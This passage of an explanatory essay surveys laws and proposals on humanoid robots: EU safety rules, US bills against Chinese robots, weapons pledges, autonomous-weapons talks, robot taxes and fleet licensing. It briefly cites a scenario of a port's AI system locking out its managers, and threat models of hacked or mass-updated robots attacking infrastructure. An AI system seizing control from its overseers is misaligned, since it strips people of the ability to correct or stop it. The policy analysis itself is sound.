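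A maker can easily satisfy that rule for a welding arm in a cage. A humanoid robot is attractive mainly because it can walk to whatever job its owner needs done next and do it. Its maker could define the task as housework and the space as the home, which might comply with the wording but would hardly limit the robot.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that keeps a machine safe. Makers have to test such a system, keep records and let a person oversee and stop it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. The Act also requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks, and its accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of these risks. The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

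Perlo and colleagues complain that the two laws overlap confusingly. One requires companies to keep safety data for a year and the other for at least six months. They call these requirements contradictory, although a company that kept the data for a year would satisfy both. They raise a more serious question about the rule that it must be possible to correct a machine "at all times". The Regulation leaves unclear whether the user, the government or a private monitoring company would make the correction, and whether they would steer the robot directly or send it new software.

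Almost any of these government responses would help in the case of the port whose AI system locked out its managers. The choice of response matters a great deal in the case of the governor who stays in office after losing an election, because his robots stop when he tells them to and so could pass every safety test.

Many safety standards for industrial robots rely on cutting the power to make a machine safe, but a two-legged humanoid robot without power falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting separate rules for robots that have to keep their balance.

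China has put more effort into producing humanoids than into restricting them. In November 2023 its industry ministry published guidelines that called for mass production by 2025 and a strong supply chain by 2027. In July 2024 a group of Shanghai industry organisations issued voluntary guidelines, which say that humanoids should not threaten human security and should protect human dignity. They also ask makers to set up warning systems and emergency plans. Early in 2026 a committee under the ministry published a framework for technical standards that includes a section on safety and ethics.

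These documents mainly address rule by machines, and only its early form, in which a machine does something dangerous and somebody needs to stop it. The Chinese government's production targets could make displacement and concentrated power more likely, by making robots cheap enough to replace workers and police officers.

### Bills against Chinese robots

Members of the US Congress worry more about where a robot comes from. On 26 March 2026, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer introduced the American Security Robotics Act, which would ban the federal government from buying or operating humanoid robots made by Chinese companies. They argued that the robots could send data to China or take orders from it, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026). The bill would still let the army and police buy them for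 research if they cut the robots' communication with China.

The ban would cover federal contractors and grant recipients, and would start a year after the bill became law. Consumers and private companies could still buy whatever robots they liked (Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*). The Senate sent the bill to its homeland security committee the day it was introduced, and the House version went to committee on 2 April (ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026*).

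The GUARD Act, which three members of the House introduced on 3 June, goes further. National security agencies would review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other countries the United States regards as adversaries. Any that failed would go on a Federal Communications Commission list that would effectively ban them nationwide. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026) adds that any robot not reviewed within a year would automatically face restrictions. A House subcommittee discussed the bill in July, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026).

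The full House also passed a bill that month to stop the military from using Chinese robots (Chen, 2026, *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies*). The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

The danger is real. The American Conservative describes a demonstration in Shanghai in which Chinese security researchers hacked a household humanoid. The robot punched a dummy to the ground and then infected other robots nearby, which attacked their own dummies. A hacker could look for the same kind of flaw in an American robot.

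Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry alliance, told Global Times that security was a pretext for American anxiety about competition (Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid*). The article also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a supply chain for an earlier version of Tesla's Optimus would cost nearly three times as much without China. As a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times has its own reasons to describe the bills this way, but American politicians have mentioned competition too. Schumer accused Chinese companies of trying to flood the market, and John Moolenaar, one of the GUARD Act's sponsors, called Chinese robots a threat to "American workers" (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026)).

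The bills would do little for American workers, whose employers could still replace them with Tesla's Optimus instead of a robot from China's Unitree. They address the danger of someone ruling through robots, but only when that person is abroad. They could even make the domestic danger slightly worse, because without Chinese robots American buyers would have few suppliers to choose from, and a disloyal supplier could corrupt a larger share of the country's robots.

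### Keeping weapons out of their hands

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, promised not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' plans where possible, and asked governments to write their own rules.

The promise binds only the companies that made it. Foundation, the maker of Phantom, did not exist at the time. Even a company that keeps its word can lose track of a robot after selling it. In 2024 the Chinese army displayed a four-legged robot that looked like one of Unitree's, with a rifle on its back. Unitree said it did not sell to the army.

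Humanoids make this kind of promise harder to keep. A four-legged robot usually needs somebody to bolt a gun onto it, but a robot with hands that can operate an electric drill could probably learn to fire a rifle designed for people. It also doesn't need a weapon to hold someone against a wall, and unarmed robots could still clear a public square, so the pledge only partly addresses rule through machines.

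Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding ban by the end of 2026 on weapons that work without human control. Investor.bg reported in July 2026 that no treaty dealt specifically with humanoid or autonomous robots in war, so the ordinary laws of war applied to them. Pathak, Foundation's chief executive, sees no reason to treat humanoids differently from armed drones.

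The Convention's members scheduled a review conference for November 2026. A new protocol to the Convention takes effect only six months after twenty countries have accepted it, and it binds only the countries that accept it, so Guterres could at best have got an agreed text by his deadline. Members decide by consensus, which means a single government can block a decision. In late 2025 more than 150 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for progress, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

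The American and Chinese governments both say that people should stay in charge. Baptista reports that the US military requires a legal review, realistic testing and "appropriate judgment" by commanders and operators. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. Neither position limits how many weapons one person may control.

A ban on governments leaving decisions to kill to software would mostly address rule by machines. It could also help against people ruling through machines. If an operator had to look through each robot's cameras and approve each shot, a ruler who wanted a massacre would need many people, as he would with human soldiers, and any of them could refuse. But he would pick loyal operators, and they might find it easier to kill from a distant office.

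But such a treaty probably wouldn't apply to the governor. The Convention normally excludes riots and other internal disturbances, though its members could write a new protocol to cover them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for treating war and policing differently, since it forbids armies to use tear gas as a method of warfare but allows police to use it on crowds. A ban on *lethal* weapons would also not cover robots that only pushed, held and arrested people.

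### What counts as a taxable robot?

Several politicians have proposed making robots' owners pay for some of the damage to workers. Benoît Hamon, the Socialist candidate in the 2017 French presidential election, wanted to tax robots and put the money towards a basic income of €750 a month. Paying that to France's roughly 52 million adults would have cost about €470 billion a year, a fifth of GDP at the time. Hamon won about 6 per cent of the vote.

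Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a narrower case for taxing robots that year. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security contributions, so if a robot does the same job, "you'd think we'd tax the robot at a similar level". He also thought the tax could usefully slow automation. In October 2025 the American senator Bernie Sanders published a report recommending a 32-hour working week and a robot tax on large companies.

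A European Parliament committee's draft of a resolution on robotics suggested making companies report how much robots contributed to their results, so that governments could consider taxing them. The full Parliament removed this suggestion in 2017.

A robot tax needs a legal definition of a robot, which the resolution shows is hard to write. Under the Parliament's definition, a smart robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, has at least some minor physical support, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings and isn't alive. The ability to learn is optional. A thermostat that responds to the weather forecast would arguably qualify, but a welding arm that repeats the same movement without sensors would not, even if it had replaced workers. The Parliament wrote this definition for questions of liability, but one written for tax would raise the same difficulty. A company could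 also avoid a tax on humanoid robots by using machines with wheels instead of legs.

Governments could tax something other than the robot itself:

| What the government taxes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Each robot | Companies redesign machines to fall outside the definition, or buy fewer, larger ones |
| Each worker whom a robot replaces | A new factory that never employed anyone pays nothing |
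| Spending on automation | Officials have to separate automation from other equipment |
| Profits or capital in general | The tax also falls on companies that employ many people |

Gates's version could be expensive. A $29,600 humanoid that lasted three years would cost about $9,900 a year to buy. If the worker and employer paid $12,500 a year in taxes, a similar charge on the robot would more than double that yearly cost. The economists Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) estimated that the best tax on robots would be only between 1 and 3.7 per cent. They weighed lower inequality against lost output, and didn't count workers' bargaining power as a benefit.

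Starting in 2018, South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Newspapers called the change the first robot tax, although companies still received some help to automate.

These proposals address workers' loss of leverage more directly than any of the safety laws do. They would replace some of the income workers lose, but not their ability to put pressure on employers by stopping work. A tax on each robot would also give the tax office a useful record of who owned large numbers of them.

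### Who may command a thousand robots?

Perlo and colleagues rated how well existing rules cover the risks from three related technologies: ordinary robots, driverless vehicles and AI agents without bodies. Accidents and privacy were better covered, but they found a significant lack of rules on lost jobs, inequality and the concentration of power for all three technologies. The American WARN Act, for example, requires large employers to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. This gives workers time to look for another job, but it doesn't give them a stake in the robots that replace them.

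The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and mostly leave out the military and the police. They also seem to slightly understate how much existing law limits the concentration of power. Competition law can stop one company from buying all its rivals, and an 1878 US law restricts the use of federal troops as police, though such a law relies on soldiers who can refuse an illegal order.

The table shows whether each measure would have stopped the governor from using two thousand police robots to stay in power.

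| Measure | Stage reached | Version it mainly addresses | Would it stop the governor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic persons | The EU dropped the idea | None | No |
| EU machinery and AI laws | Passed, with many duties still to start | Rule by machines | No, since he can stop his robots whenever he likes |
| Chinese guidelines | Voluntary, or aimed at industry | Rule by machines | No |
| US bills on Chinese robots | In Congress in July 2026 | Rule through machines, from abroad | Not if he bought American ones |
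| Makers' pledge | Voluntary since 2022 | Rule through machines | Only if he needed armed robots and his supplier had signed |
| Ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Under discussion in Geneva | Rule by machines | Probably not, since he isn't fighting a war |
| Robot taxes | Mostly proposals | Loss of leverage | No |

Safety rules can worsen the problem of who commands the robots. A regulator who discovers a dangerous fault wants the maker to correct every robot immediately. In December 2023, under pressure from the American road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about two million cars and fixed most of them by sending out new software. That was much safer than waiting for the drivers to visit a garage. But a company with this ability, or anyone who takes it over, can also use software updates to give all its machines different instructions overnight.

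Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, written for the American research organisation RAND, that a single software update could put millions of robots under an enemy's control. In one of their scenarios, hijacked robots and vehicles attack oil tanks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while others block the roads so that emergency services can't get through. They also point out that robots and AI users already greatly outnumber the officials meant to oversee them.

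Vermeer and colleagues suggest building robots for particular jobs, requiring a minimum level of security and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities, such as great mobility with skilled hands and a powerful onboard computer. A robot that can only load a dishwasher, for example, would be little use for policing. But general-purpose humanoids combine these abilities, and buyers want them because they can do many jobs. They accept that few, if any, such restrictions would come without an economic cost.

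Their paper is mostly about attackers who seize robots from their rightful owners, and it treats officials as everyone else's protectors. A rule for the governor would have to limit rightful owners and officials as well. It might borrow from existing laws on other machines. The EU requires every drone flight to have a pilot responsible for it, and American drones have to broadcast their identity and position. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for a self-driving car.

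A government could adapt these rules for large groups of robots in public places. It could require a licence to command more than, say, a hundred robots, publish a list of licence holders, and require an independent body's approval for any update that changes whose orders the robots follow. Approval would delay some urgent repairs, so the government might exempt updates that only shut a robot down. The body would need to be outside the governor's control, and it could not stop a national government that ignored it.

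San Francisco has shown that elected officials can at least decide such questions before a crisis. In November 2022, its board of supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use robots to kill in extreme cases. The police had about a dozen working robots, all controlled by people and most meant for handling bombs. After protests, the board reversed its decision a week later.
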